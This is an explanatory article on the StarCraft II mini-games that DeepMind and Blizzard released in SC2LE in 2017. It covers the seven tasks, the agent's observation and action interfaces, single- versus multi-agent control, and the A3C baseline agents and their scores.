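# The StarCraft II mini-games as a test of reinforcement learning, and their limits beyond single-agent control

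## What are the StarCraft II mini-games, and why were they made?

The StarCraft II mini-games are seven small scenarios inside the commercial strategy game StarCraft II. Researchers use them to test programs that learn by trial and error. DeepMind, Google's AI research company, and Blizzard Entertainment, which makes the game, released them in August 2017 as part of the StarCraft II Learning Environment (SC2LE). In each mini-game, a single learning program plays as the player and has one task, such as walking to a marker or producing soldiers. It scores points until time runs out. The shortest mini-games take two minutes, while a normal match can take an hour and its only result is a win, loss or tie.

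### The game

Blizzard published the first StarCraft in 1998 and StarCraft II in 2010. Both are real-time strategy games, in which players give orders at the same time, as fast as they can, while the game keeps running. Vinyals, Ewalds and colleagues (2017) divide winning into four tasks in *StarCraft II*, the paper released with the mini-games. A player must gather resources, construct buildings that produce units, assemble an army, and then destroy every building the opponent owns.

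StarCraft II has two resources, minerals and a gas called vespene. Workers mine minerals from patches on the ground, collect gas from geysers, and carry both to a central building. Basic soldiers cost only minerals, while more advanced units and technologies also cost gas. The central building also produces new workers, so spending early income on workers increases later income. Small inefficiencies add up. In *General Strategy*, a guide to the first StarCraft, Blizzard points out that only one worker can mine a patch at a time, so sending all four starting workers to the same patch leaves three waiting.

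A player never sees the whole battlefield. Fog of war hides every part of the map outside the sight of the player's own units, including whatever the opponent is building there. To find out, the player must send a unit to look, and often loses it. The camera separately limits the player to one screenful of detail, with a coarse overview of the rest on the minimap, so the player's units can see places that are off screen.

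Players divide the game's skills into two groups. Micromanagement, or "micro", is the detailed control of individual units, mostly in combat, such as pulling back a wounded soldier or choosing which enemy to shoot. Macromanagement, or "macro", covers the economy, the buildings, the technology and the choice of which units to produce. Micro plays out over seconds and macro over minutes. In *Replicating DeepMind StarCraft II Reinforcement Learning Benchmark with Actor-Critic Methods*, Ring (2018) says most professionals perform around 400 actions a minute, and argues that the ability to balance macro and micro often separates the best players from the others. The two skills overlap a little, since sending four workers to four different mineral patches serves the economy but takes the same unit-by-unit clicking as a fight.

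StarCraft II has three playable races with different units and buildings, but the mini-games use only a few of these. The learning program fights with marines, the basic infantry of the human race, the Terrans. Marines shoot from a distance. Their enemies are from the Zerg, an insect-like race. *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Micro Battles in StarCraft 2* (Prins, 2023) describes the three kinds that appear. A zergling is small, attacks only at close range, and is generally weaker than a marine. A roach shoots, like a marine, but is stronger. A baneling runs up to its target and explodes, damaging everything nearby.

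### Learning from rewards

Reinforcement learning trains a program without showing it correct answers. The program, or agent, receives an observation of the game, chooses an action, and gets a numerical reward. This cycle repeats until the end of the episode, which in a mini-game is one run of the scenario. The agent's rule for choosing actions is called its policy, and here it is usually a neural network. Training adjusts the network so that actions that led to more reward become more likely.

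The agent has to care about later rewards as well as the next one. Vinyals and colleagues define the quantity that it tries to maximise, the return, as a weighted sum:

G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

Here r₁ is the next reward, r₂ the one after it, and so on. The discount factor γ, usually slightly below 1, makes distant rewards count for less. If γ is 0.99, a reward that comes 100 steps later keeps about 37 per cent of its value, and one that comes 300 steps later keeps about 5 per cent.

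The full game is very hard to learn under this scheme. The reward that matters is +1 for a win, 0 for a tie and −1 for a loss, and it arrives only once, after thousands of steps. The agent then has to work out which of its thousands of actions led to the result. Ring illustrates this credit assignment problem with noughts and crosses: a player sets a trap, the opponent falls into it, and the reward comes on the final move although an earlier move secured the win. Dainese, in a master's thesis on training agents for the mini-games, gives this difficulty as one reason for creating them.

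Even with the same army and enemy, the learning problem is also quite different depending on whether control is centralised or decentralised. Under centralised control, one policy commands all the units, such as nine marines, as a human player would. It can use what any of the nine has spotted, and it can send four left and five right as parts of a single plan. Under decentralised control, each marine has its own agent, which acts only on what that marine can observe. The agent for a marine on the left flank may not know that a roach has appeared on the right.

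The mini-games use centralised control, whereas the StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge (SMAC), a set of combat scenarios from 2019, uses decentralised control. *SMAClite*, a paper on a lighter version of SMAC, explains that every unit on the learning side has its own agent and that all the agents receive one shared reward, which depends on the damage they do. The documentation of DI-engine's *SMAC* makes the same distinction between SMAC and DeepMind's original tools.

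### The release of August 2017

Vinyals, Gaffney and Ewalds (2017) announced the release on 9 August in *DeepMind and Blizzard open StarCraft II as an AI research environment*. Blizzard contributed a programming interface to the game, which for the first time included tools for Linux, the operating system used for most large-scale machine learning. It also supplied anonymised recordings of human matches, 65,000 at first, with more than half a million to follow within weeks. DeepMind contributed PySC2, a Python package through which an agent observes and acts in the game. The release also included the mini-games and a joint research paper.

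StarCraft II appealed to the two companies because it was hard in several ways. The map is mostly hidden, and the effects of an early decision may not show for many minutes. Even on a small screen of 84 by 84 positions, Vinyals and colleagues counted roughly 100 million possible actions, compared with about ten in the Atari games previously favoured for this kind of research. The game also had many strong human players to measure against, and in 2017 amateurs could still beat the best StarCraft programs.

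Vinyals and colleagues said they made the mini-games to investigate elements of StarCraft II in isolation and to provide smaller steps towards playing the full game.

Isolating one part of the game makes an agent's failures easier to explain. An agent that loses a full match may have mined too slowly, scouted badly or fought one battle badly, and the result does not show which. In a scenario that contains only a battle, slow mining and bad scouting cannot be the cause.

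The mini-games were needed as steps toward the full game partly because DeepMind's first agents could not win a single match against its easiest built-in opponent. When every method scores zero, researchers can't tell which is better, and the agents have no successes to learn from. In a mini-game, even an agent that clicks at random will sometimes score a point.

Treating the mini-games as steps toward the full game, rather than only as a way to isolate parts of it, assumes that what an agent learns in them will help it in the full game. A scenario could be an excellent test of how well an agent fights roaches and still be worthless as preparation for a match.

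The mini-games lack part of what made StarCraft attractive as a test. Vinyals and colleagues list as an advantage of commercial games that other people designed them to be difficult and interesting for humans, so researchers cannot tune the challenge to suit their own algorithms. This is true of StarCraft II but only partly true of the mini-games. Blizzard created the units and their abilities, but DeepMind's researchers helped to choose the goals, points and time limits. In BuildMarines they also cut the permitted actions to the minimum that the task requires, and they concede that the task would be significantly harder otherwise. This does not make the mini-games bad tests, but the researchers who helped to design them were also building the agents to be tested.

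Researchers had already trained agents on micromanagement battles in the first StarCraft, and the announcement describes mini-games as an established technique. SC2LE added a common set of mini-games that anyone could download, with reference scores from people and programs.

### The seven tasks

The table gives the mini-games in rough order of difficulty.

| Mini-game | Start | Goal | Reward | Time limit | Must the camera move? | Skill tested |
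|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MoveToBeacon | 1 marine | Reach a beacon, again and again | +1 per beacon reached | 120 s | No | Giving a basic movement order |
| CollectMineralShards | 2 marines | Pick up mineral shards | Rises with the shards collected | 120 s | No | Moving two units efficiently |
| FindAndDefeatZerglings | 3 marines | Find and kill zerglings across a map | +1 per zergling killed, −1 per marine lost | 180 s | Yes | Exploring under fog of war |
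| DefeatRoaches | 9 marines against 4 roaches | Kill wave after wave of roaches | +10 per roach killed, −1 per marine lost | 120 s | No | Concentrating fire |
| DefeatZerglingsAndBanelings | 9 marines against a mixed group | Kill wave after wave of both | +5 per enemy killed, −1 per marine lost | 120 s | No | Positioning and avoidance |
| CollectMineralsAndGas | A limited base | Gather as much as possible | Total resources collected | 420 s | No | Economic planning |
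| BuildMarines | A limited base | Train as many marines as possible | Rises with each marine trained | 900 s | No | Planning a long chain of steps |

The time limits come from *Community mini-games for pySC2 Starcraft II Learning Environment*, a collection of player-made scenarios that reproduces PySC2's list of maps with a limit beside each name. *Startcraft pysc2 minigames*, a similar collection, gives the same seven limits, but its wording is so close that it hardly counts as a separate check. Prins separately gives three minutes for FindAndDefeatZerglings. Vinyals and colleagues mention the camera as a requirement only in that mini-game, and the table follows them.

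The mini-games are short. DeepMind's first agents acted once every eight game updates. At the game's "normal" speed of 16 updates a second, they could make 240 decisions in a two-minute mini-game and 1,800 in BuildMarines, which lasts fifteen minutes.

MoveToBeacon tests whether an agent works at all. Vinyals and colleagues call it a unit test, the programmer's term for a quick check that one component does its job. The best strategy is to order the marine to the beacon, wait, and repeat when the next beacon appears. Since the marine walks at a fixed speed, an agent can gain little from a more complex strategy.

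CollectMineralShards adds a second marine, which creates a small routing problem. The shards lie around an area that fits within the visible part of the map, according to *Asynchronous Advantage Actor-Critic Agent for Starcraft II* (Alghanem and P G, 2018). An agent can do passably by selecting both marines and moving them as a pair, but two marines on the same path collect no more than one would. Ring notes that the best strategy moves both at the same time, which means splitting the shards between them and giving each its own orders.

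In FindAndDefeatZerglings, three marines start in the centre of the map, with zerglings scattered through the fog around them. The zerglings don't move, as Alghanem and P G observe, so the difficulty is finding them. Prins recommends keeping the marines together, so that all three can shoot the same zergling before it does much harm, and planning a route that never revisits explored ground. Splitting up would cover the map faster, but the agent could lose a marine and therefore lose a point. The agent also needs a way to tell where it has already been.

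DefeatRoaches has no fog and nothing to search for. Nine marines face four roaches, and according to Prins the marines can win only if they attack together and concentrate on one roach at a time. A wounded roach shoots as hard as a healthy one, so damage helps only once it kills. If the nine marines together need a time T to kill one roach and all shoot the same target, the roaches die at T, 2T, 3T and 4T, which gives them a total of 10T of shooting time. If the marines spread their fire evenly, all four roaches survive until 4T and get 16T. The real difference is larger because each marine that dies reduces the group's firepower.

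Each time the agent clears the roaches, four new ones appear and five more marines arrive as reinforcements. Take an agent that kills two waves and loses ten marines in doing so. Its score is

8 × 10 − 10 = 70.

An agent that has lost ten marines after two waves still has nine, as many as it started with, because it has had 9 + 5 + 5 = 19 in total. Five losses a wave is therefore the break-even rate, and an agent that keeps to it gains 40 − 5 = 35 points a wave until time runs out. If it loses fewer, its army grows and kills the next wave faster, while heavier losses shrink the army until a wave destroys it. Losing a marine therefore hurts the score mainly because that marine can't help kill later roaches, and only slightly through the one-point penalty. Oddly, the penalty also means that an agent that attacks clumsily and loses all nine marines without killing a roach scores −9, which is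 worse than the zero of an agent that manages to avoid the fight.

DefeatZerglingsAndBanelings keeps the same format but changes the enemy, which calls for different tactics. Marines in a tight group can all shoot at once, which works well against roaches, but a single baneling explosion can hit the whole group. The agent has to shoot the banelings before they arrive or spread the marines out, while the zerglings are also closing in. An agent that had only memorised "stay together and attack" would do badly. According to Ring, the scenario tests precise navigation and avoidance.

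The last two mini-games involve no combat. In CollectMineralsAndGas, the agent runs a small base and is scored on the total minerals and gas its workers collect. Spending minerals does not lower the score, so the agent loses no points by buying a worker, and each extra worker adds to income for the rest of the episode. A good agent keeps producing workers and sets up a second base. This is hard to learn because a clumsy order that pulls workers away from the minerals lowers the reward at once, while the benefit of a good investment shows up only later, mixed in with income that would have arrived anyway.

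The delay is much longer in BuildMarines. The agent must produce workers, gather minerals, build supply depots (which raise the number of units a player may own), build barracks, and then train marines. It earns no points until the first marine is trained. *A Narration-based Reward Shaping Approach using Grounded Natural Language Commands* (2019) calls BuildMarines the hardest of the seven for this reason. Vinyals and colleagues also judged it the most strategically demanding, and perhaps the closest to the full game. But the marines never have to fight, and there is no opponent to scout or outguess.

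The top and bottom of this ranking are largely undisputed, but the order in the middle is subjective. Dainese calls MoveToBeacon really basic, rates CollectMineralShards and FindAndDefeatZerglings as intermediate, and considers DefeatZerglingsAndBanelings already challenging for a person who has never played StarCraft II. Dainese had limited computing power and chose these four as the least complex of the seven, but left out DefeatRoaches, which the table places lower than DefeatZerglingsAndBanelings. The order of difficulty for people may differ from the order of how long a network takes to learn each task.

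### Map files and home-made scenarios

Each mini-game is a StarCraft II map file (.SC2Map), which anyone can make with the game's own map editor. Vinyals and colleagues encouraged researchers to make their own and to define in the map which actions are legal, what earns points, and when the task ends. Such rules are easy to overlook when they are written into the agent's code instead. If the rules are in the map, two laboratories that download the same file face the same task and can compare scores directly.

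The map file does not fix every setting. According to the documentation of DeepMind's *PySC2*, separate Python configuration files can also set player and time limits, and can choose whether the agent's score comes from the result of the game or from the points in the map, so two groups with identical maps can run slightly different tests.

Players and researchers accepted the invitation to make their own mini-games. *Community mini-games for pySC2 Starcraft II Learning Environment* collects more than half a dozen scenarios by different makers, many of them built around a single trick of the game. In FlowerFields, the agent has four marauders, a heavier kind of Terran infantry, which start in two pairs on opposite sides of four enemy gun emplacements. It has 60 seconds to destroy the guns. The intended solution is to bring the pairs together first, because two marauders alone will lose. In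 MarineRescue, which is more elaborate, the agent must find stranded marines and load them into a transport aircraft while banelings wander the map. The agent gains a point for each marine on board, loses one for each marine killed, and gains eight for a full transport that gets away. The scenario has ten difficulty levels.

PredictBattleOutcome shows how easily a home-made task can go wrong. Two random armies march at each other, and the agent is supposed to predict early on which will win. But the listed reward is +1 if the Terran army dies and −1 if the Zerg army dies, so the agent's prediction doesn't affect it. To get a meaningful score, a researcher would have to work outside the map, collecting the predictions and comparing them with the outcomes.

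*Towards Accurate Generative Models of Video* (2018) used the mini-game format to produce test footage for programs that generate video, rather than to train agents. One of its scenarios is a version of CollectMineralShards with two marines in random positions and 20 shards. Settings in the map files can make a scene simpler or more complicated without changing the core task.

*Meta Reinforcement Learning with Autonomous Inference of Subtask Dependencies* (2020) introduced custom scenarios, including Defeat Zerglings and Defeat Hydralisks, in which the agent must gather resources and put up the right buildings to prepare for a battle. None of the seven original mini-games requires an agent to run an economy and then fight with what it has produced. In another custom scenario, Build Battlecruiser, the agent has 2,400 steps, or 20 minutes of game time, to produce one warship that requires a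 lot of resources. It receives +1 if it succeeds and −1 if the time runs out.

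## How does an agent see and act, and why does the design assume one controller?

In the mini-games, an agent plays through PySC2, which gives it roughly the same interface as a human player, with one screen, one minimap, one cursor and one order at a time. The agent sees the game as a stack of grids, picks one of about 300 commands, and then waits eight game updates before picking another. All its units have to share that single stream of commands.

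### What the agent observes

StarCraft II draws a three-dimensional picture for human players. Instead of this picture, the first version of PySC2 gave agents feature layers, which are grids that each show one property of the visible game. One layer holds the type of unit at each position, another its hit points (its remaining health), and another its owner. The agent doesn't have to learn to recognise a marine by its appearance, because the unit-type layer has the marine's code number at that position.

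The layers come in two sets, one for the minimap and one for the screen. Both sets include some properties, such as owner and visibility, but only the screen layers include unit type and hit points. *A Narration-based Reward Shaping Approach using Grounded Natural Language Commands* lists the full input for an agent on BuildMarines: 7 minimap layers and 13 screen layers of 64 by 64 positions each, plus 13 features without a position. The layers hold 20 × 4,096 = 81,920 values.

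Some layers hold quantities, such as hit points or terrain height, where 40 means twice as much as 20. Others hold codes, such as unit type, where the size of the number has no meaning. A network that processed these codes as quantities would treat unit type 48 as slightly more of something than type 47. The first agents built by Vinyals and colleagues therefore began by replacing each code with a set of learned numbers.

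Researchers choose the resolution of the feature layers. The screen is 24 game units wide and a marine is about 0.75 wide, so a marine is about two positions wide on a 64 by 64 grid and only one on a 32 by 32 grid. Vinyals and colleagues tried playing from the feature layers and found that 64 by 64 was enough for a person to select and control small units individually.

Along with the grids, the agent gets the information a human reads from the panels around the screen: its minerals and gas, details of the selected units, what the buildings are producing, and a list of currently available actions.

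This is close to the human view but not identical. The feature layers show the map from directly above, so units stay the same size wherever they stand, and each position covers the same amount of ground. The human camera is angled, so compared with a person, the agent sees slightly more at the front of the view and slightly less at the back. Agents can also now play from ordinary colour images, which were added in version 2.0, according to Google DeepMind's *Releases*, the PySC2 change log.

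### What the agent can do

To move a marine, a human player presses a key, perhaps holds shift to queue the order, and clicks on the destination. PySC2 combines these steps into one action, move_screen(queued, screen). Every action consists of a function identifier, which names the kind of command, followed by the arguments it needs. Vinyals and colleagues defined about 300 function identifiers and 13 types of argument, ranging from a yes-or-no choice to a point on the screen. The list later grew, and *Applying supervised and reinforcement learning methods to create neural-network-based agents* (2021) counts 573 actions.

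There are far fewer functions than ways to fill in their arguments. The table shows how many ways there are for a few functions when the screen and minimap are both 64 by 64.

| Function | What it does | Arguments | Variants |
|---|---|---|---|
| no_op | Nothing | None | 1 |
| select_army | Selects all combat units | Replace or add to selection (2) | 2 |
| move_camera | Moves the view | Minimap point (4,096) | 4,096 |
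| move_screen | Sends the selected units to a point | Now or queued (2), screen point (4,096) | 8,192 |
| select_point | Selects the unit at a point | Mode (4), screen point (4,096) | 16,384 |
| select_rect | Selects the units inside a box | Replace or add (2), two corners (4,096 each) | 33,554,432 |

On a screen of 84 by 84, select_rect alone has 2 × 7,056 × 7,056 variants, or 99.6 million. Nearly all of the action space therefore consists of selection boxes, which probably explains DeepMind's figure of roughly 100 million actions for a screen of that size.

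The choice is easier than these large numbers make it sound. With two marines on the screen, a box can select only the left one, only the right one, both or neither, so millions of different boxes have the same result. An untrained agent has no way of knowing this.

How much a large set of actions slows learning depends on the game. In *Action Space Shaping in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Kanervisto, Scheller and Hautamäki (2020) trained agents on a toy task of reaching a goal. When the player steered like a tank, agents learned more slowly the more buttons they had. But in six Atari games, there was no clear difference on average between the full set of 18 actions and smaller sets with only the useful ones. Going from 6 actions to 18 is a much smaller change than going from 18 to 34 million, so the Atari result is weak evidence that agents could cope with StarCraft's action set.

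The agent can also act only at a limited rate, which Vinyals and colleagues put at about 180 actions a minute and considered reasonable for an intermediate player. The exact rate depends on the game speed. It is 168 actions a minute at the "fast" speed of 22.4 updates a second, and 120 at the "normal" speed of 16. Human players range from about 30 to 300 actions a minute, and professionals often briefly exceed 500.

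An agent's action count is only loosely comparable with a human's, because StarCraft's own counter records an order with a target as two actions and a camera movement as none, while each takes one turn in PySC2.

### Splitting one huge choice into small ones

A policy has to give every possible action a probability. Listing them all would take more than 33 million numbers for select_rect alone, at every step. Vinyals and colleagues point out that the chain rule of probability offers a way around this:

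π(a|s) = ∏ π(aˡ | a^(<l), s), for l from 0 to L

Here s is what the agent observes, a⁰ is the function identifier, a¹ to aᴸ are its arguments, and a^(<l) stands for everything chosen before step l. The agent first picks the function, then picks the first argument knowing the function, then picks the next argument knowing both. For a box selection this gives

π(a|s) = π(select_rect | s) × π(add or replace | select_rect, s) × π(corner 1 | earlier choices, s) × π(corner 2 | earlier choices, s).

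Once the network has picked select_rect, it needs only 2 + 4,096 + 4,096 = 8,194 probabilities to choose the arguments. Because the chain rule is exact, any policy over the full list can also be written in this form. In principle the choices can be made in any order, but it is natural to start with the function, since where to click depends on the purpose of the click.

The first baseline agents used a cruder version. They chose the function and all the arguments independently of each other:

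π(a|s) = ∏ π(aˡ | s)

This is simpler to build, but the choice of where to click no longer depends on what the click will do. Suppose an agent is undecided between two sensible actions, selecting the marine at point P or sending the marine it has already selected to a mineral shard at point Q. It gives each function and each point a probability of one half. A quarter of the time it selects the marine at P, and a quarter of the time it sends the selected marine to Q, as intended. The other half of the time, the function and the point don't match, so it tries to select the shard or sends the selected marine to the spot where the other is standing.

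One of the baseline networks also chose the horizontal and vertical coordinates separately. If it rated two shards equally, one at (10, 50) and one at (50, 10), half its clicks would land at (10, 10) or (50, 50), where there is nothing. Another network avoided this problem by giving each screen position a single score.

Choosing the parts independently does the most harm early in training, when an agent is still exploring. It wastes many of the attempts it has to learn from on combinations that make no sense. An agent that has settled on a single action for each situation loses nothing, since each part has only one likely value. Later agents went back to the chain rule. The 2021 study samples the action first and then its parameters one by one, and *AlphaStar Unplugged* (Mathieu, Ozair and colleagues, 2023) does the same with agents for the full game.

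### Masking unavailable actions

Many of the functions can't be used at a given moment. An agent can't move units when it has none selected, and it can't train a marine without a barracks. Human players see their options in a panel on the screen, and PySC2 gives the agent an equivalent list and treats any action outside it as an error.

To prevent such errors, researchers mask the unavailable functions. The network scores every function, and a standard formula turns the scores into probabilities. Masking replaces the score of each unavailable function with a very large negative number, so that its probability becomes practically zero and the probabilities of the available functions rise to make up the difference. If four functions have equal scores, each has a probability of 25 per cent. Masking two of them raises the other two to 50 per cent each.

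*Gym-μRTS* (2021), a paper on a simplified strategy game for research, explains that the mask must also apply when the network learns from the action. The update then leaves the scores of the invalid actions unchanged. In what the paper calls the naive version, the agent chooses with the mask but learns as if there were no mask. In the example above, it would take an action with a probability of 50 per cent and then compute the update as if the probability had been 25 per cent.

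*A Closer Look at Invalid Action Masking in Policy Gradient Algorithms* (Huang and Ontañón, 2020) gives a theoretical justification for masking and shows in experiments that it matters more as the number of invalid actions grows. Masking is therefore especially useful in StarCraft II, where most actions are invalid most of the time.

The baseline agents masked only the function identifier. This stopped an agent from giving a move order with nothing selected, but the agent could still take legal, pointless actions, such as drawing a box around empty ground or sending a marine into a corner.

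### Two marines and one cursor

CollectMineralShards shows how this interface affects teamwork. Two marines, A and B, stand in the middle of the screen, with one shard to the left and one to the right. The agent has to send A left and B right, starting with nothing selected.

| Decision | Command | What changes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | select_point on A | A lights up in the "selected" layer, and move_screen joins the list of available actions |
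| 2 | move_screen to the left shard | A starts walking |
| 3 | select_point on B | B replaces A as the selected unit, and A keeps walking |
| 4 | move_screen to the right shard | B starts walking |

B sets off two decisions after A, a delay of 16 game updates, or one second at normal speed. Their teamwork consists entirely of the order in which one agent gives its commands. Neither A nor B decides anything, and nobody told them to cooperate.

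Coordinating the marines therefore becomes a scheduling problem. A two-minute mini-game has about 240 decisions. If each order to a single marine takes two decisions, the agent can give at most 120 orders, or 60 to each marine. If it instead selects both marines at the start and moves them as a pair, it can use the remaining decisions to give about 239 orders. Splitting the marines up collects more shards but takes more commands.

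The agent can make fewer decisions by queueing orders. Sending two marines to five shards each takes 20 decisions if the agent switches marines after every order. If it instead selects marine A and queues five moves, then does the same for marine B, it needs 12. But it has to plan both routes in advance.

The agent also has to remember what it has done, because the original feature layers show where a marine is but not where it is going. At decision 3, an agent without memory can see that A is no longer selected but not that A already has an order. DeepMind later added units' orders to the observations in version 3.0.

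The interface makes units easier to control as a group than individually, which is a more serious problem in combat. To spread out nine marines before a baneling arrives, giving each its own destination, an agent needs 18 decisions. These take nine seconds at normal speed, and the baneling will probably arrive sooner. It is faster to draw a box around half the marines and send them left, then box the other half and send them right, which takes four decisions and two seconds. Concentrating fire takes only two decisions, one to select all nine marines and one to order them to attack the same roach.

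### Why copy the human interface?

In earlier StarCraft research, programs often gave each unit its own order directly instead of using a cursor. Vinyals and colleagues accept that both styles have advantages, and give three reasons for choosing the one human players use.

The designers expected the human-like interface to make learning from recordings of human matches simpler. A recording contains selections, clicks and camera movements, and an agent with the same controls can imitate them almost directly. Agents can't reproduce some human actions exactly because their camera angle is different. The human-like interface also isn't necessary for learning from recordings, since Mathieu and colleagues trained agents on about 1.4 million human matches using an interface that addresses units directly.

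They also wanted to avoid an unrealistic command rate. A program that instructs every unit separately may need thousands of actions a minute, and could win through superhuman speed. With one cursor and a fixed rate, it has to choose which units to command next. Command rate was still a concern when DeepMind's later full-game program, AlphaStar, reached the level of the top human league. Its team stressed that the program now viewed the world through a camera and had stronger limits on its actions. However, a researcher can impose a speed limit on any interface.

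The remaining reason is that Blizzard designed StarCraft II for people with a mouse, a keyboard and limited attention. Vinyals and colleagues argue that having to balance strategy, economy and army control makes the game more interesting. Players spend much of their effort looking around, and moving the camera is the most common human action in the recordings, at 43 per cent of the total.

This is a good argument for the full game but a weaker one for the mini-games. DefeatRoaches has no economy to neglect during the battle, and only FindAndDefeatZerglings requires the agent to move the camera. The agent still has to divide its attention among its marines, but that is a smaller demand.

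### The raw interface

SC2LE also came with a raw interface that bypasses the human controls. It gives a program a list of all visible units with their type, owner, coordinates, health and other properties. Fog of war still applies, but there is no camera, so the program sees everything visible on the map at once. Each unit has an identifier, and the program can give it an order without selecting it first.

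The raw interface reduces the four decisions in the example above to two, moving A left and moving B right. Vinyals and colleagues call this representation simpler and more precise, but say that it counts as "cheating" in a comparison with humans. They used none of its data to train their agents. In the first release, the raw interface was mainly for visualisation and for programs with hand-written rules, and agents could not use it properly through PySC2 until version 3.0.

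The raw interface removes the cursor but increases the number of possible actions. Mathieu and colleagues estimate about 10²⁶ per game step, because one order can go to any subset of the player's units. A player with 50 units has 2⁵⁰ subsets to choose from, or about 10¹⁵, before deciding what the units should do. Their agents pick seven arguments in sequence, each depending on the ones before: the function, how long to wait before acting again, whether to queue the order, whether to repeat it, which units should carry it out, which unit to target, and which point on the map. The choice of units is itself a sequence of up to 64 picks. Because the waiting time is part of the action, these agents choose when to act instead of acting every eight updates.

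They are still centralised, because one network reads the whole list of units and commands all of them, just as the mini-game agents command everything through the cursor. The raw interface makes it easy to give each unit its own agent but does not require it.

### What "single-agent" means here

Vinyals and colleagues describe StarCraft II as a multi-agent problem in two senses. Several players compete for influence and resources, and each player controls up to hundreds of units that must work together.

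The seven mini-games have neither kind of multi-agent learning. Each has one learner, which receives one reward for everything its side does. MoveToBeacon, CollectMineralShards, CollectMineralsAndGas and BuildMarines have no opponent. The zerglings, roaches and banelings in the other three follow the game's built-in behaviour and do not learn. The marines have to work together, but one policy controls them all. *The StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge* (Samvelyan, Rashid and colleagues, 2019) calls an agent in this role a "puppeteer", in contrast to its own scenarios, where each unit has a separate agent.

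The mini-games can fairly be described as designed for single-agent control, although their makers did not state this as a goal. Single-agent control follows from copying the human interface, because a human player is a single controller.

The interface would also make it hard to divide control among several agents. If nine agents each ran one marine in DefeatRoaches through the standard controls, they would share one selection, one camera and one command every eight updates. Whenever one agent selected its marine, it would deselect another agent's. The agents would need rules for taking turns, and most of what they learned might be how to share the controls.

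Later versions of PySC2 allow two learning players. In version 2.0, Google DeepMind added support for several players and for self-play, in which an agent trains against a copy of itself. The two players can have different kinds of observation. The PySC2 documentation includes a command that starts a match between two agents on a small map called Simple64.

This adds competition between players, but each player still commands a whole side, so no army is split among several agents. The change log for version 3.0 mentions a bug in the game that caused two players with the same name to control the same side, which DeepMind fixed by making names unique. The new option also doesn't change the tasks, which give only one side a goal and a score.

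Researchers can still build a team of agents on top of PySC2. *Two-Bridge* (Panda, Ambadkar and colleagues, 2026) uses raw commands to give each marine its own set of actions: do nothing, move in one of eight directions, or attack a particular enemy. Against five enemies, each marine has 14 actions, and a mask rules out those that are currently impossible. One policy can control all five marines, or each marine can have its own agent, without any change to the scenario. A single policy faces 14⁵ = 537,824 combinations of orders at each step, while each separate agent chooses from only 14 actions but has to account for what the other four are doing.

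## How well did the first agents play?

DeepMind's first agents played most of the mini-games at about the level of a beginner. They matched people at walking a marine to a beacon, and they scored more than twice as many points as a novice against roaches. But on BuildMarines the best trained agent averaged 6 marines, while the novice averaged 138 and a professional-level player 133. Vinyals and colleagues published these scores in August 2017 to show how hard each mini-game was for standard methods. Later agents beat the scores within a year. Zambaldi, Raposo and colleagues reported an average of 123 marines in *Relational Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018).

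### The learning algorithm

The agents learned with A3C (asynchronous advantage actor-critic), which Mnih, Badia and colleagues introduced in *Asynchronous Methods for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2016). A3C reached a higher average score on 57 Atari games than the best earlier methods, in half the training time and without a graphics processor. These results made it an obvious choice for a first attempt at StarCraft II.

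An A3C network has two outputs. The "actor" is the policy π(a|s). The "critic" is a number v(s), the network's prediction of the return it will get from the current situation. After each stretch of play, the algorithm changes the network's weights (the numbers that determine its outputs) in the direction

(G − v(s)) ∇log π(a|s) + β (G − v(s)) ∇v(s) + η ∇H(π)

G is the return that followed action a, and ∇ is the change in the weights that increases a quantity fastest. The constants β and η set the strength of the second and third terms. In the 2017 paper, the third term lacks the ∇ and has the opposite sign, which would reward the wrong thing, so the version above follows Mnih and colleagues.

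The first term is the policy gradient. G − v(s) estimates the advantage, or how much better the result was than the network predicted. The update makes the action more likely if this estimate is positive and less likely if it is negative. Subtracting the prediction helps because the agent often scores points whatever it does. In CollectMineralsAndGas, some income follows nearly every action, so without the subtraction the algorithm would strengthen good and bad actions alike and take far longer to tell them apart.

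The second term improves the critic by moving v(s) towards G.

The third term is an entropy bonus. Entropy, H, measures how evenly the policy spreads its probabilities. With two actions, H is 0.69 if each has a probability of 50 per cent and 0.06 if one has 99 per cent. The bonus favours more even probabilities, so that the agent doesn't settle on one behaviour before it has tried others. Vinyals and colleagues weighted the bonus by 0.001 and applied it separately to the choice of function and to each argument.

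The algorithm also needs a value for G before the episode is over. It uses the n-step return, which adds up the next n rewards and lets the critic estimate the rest:

G = r₁ + γr₂ + … + γⁿ⁻¹rₙ + γⁿv(sₙ)

Suppose a marine picks up a shard worth one point on the third step, the critic then predicts a further return of 10, and γ is 0.99. The 3-step return is 0.99² × 1 + 0.99³ × 10 = 10.68. If the critic predicted 9 at the start, the advantage is +1.68, and the first action becomes more likely. If it predicted 12, the advantage is −1.32, and the same action becomes less likely even though it led to a point.

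DeepMind's agents learned from stretches of up to 40 decisions, or 20 seconds of play at normal speed. A reward directly affects only the decisions in its own stretch. Earlier decisions get credit only indirectly, after the critic has learned that the situations they lead to are promising. This limit matters little in MoveToBeacon, where a marine reaches the beacon within seconds, but a great deal in BuildMarines.

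Successive moments of one game look almost the same, and a network that learns from them alone can become unstable. A3C therefore runs many copies of the game at once, 64 in this case. It is called asynchronous because each copy has its own thread, which computes updates and applies them to a shared network without waiting for the others. OpenAI found that A2C, a synchronous version that averages over all the copies before each update, did better than OpenAI's own asynchronous versions.

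### Three networks

Vinyals and colleagues trained three networks that differed in how they handled space and memory. All three received the same feature layers and chose the function and its arguments independently of each other.

Atari-net lightly adapts a network that had worked on Atari games. It passes the grids through two convolutional layers, which slide small filters over a grid and apply the same computation at each stop. The filters move four positions at a time in the first layer and two in the second, so a 64 by 64 grid shrinks to roughly an eighth of its width. The network then flattens everything into one list of numbers, which it uses to compute the horizontal and vertical coordinates of a click.

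Atari-net compresses the screen image until most exact positions are lost. This is reasonable for an Atari game, where the output is a joystick movement and the network needs only the approximate locations of objects. But a StarCraft agent has to click on a particular spot, so Atari-net must reconstruct an exact position from the compressed image.

FullyConv avoids this by keeping the grids at full resolution from input to output. It processes the screen and the minimap separately, with filters that move one position at a time, and stacks the results. It copies information without a position, such as the mineral count, to every point of the grid. A final filter then scores each position as a place to click. Because the same filters run everywhere, what the network learns about clicking on a beacon applies wherever the beacon appears. Vinyals and colleagues acknowledge that the design is flawed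 because it lines up the screen and minimap position by position, although the two grids show areas of different sizes.

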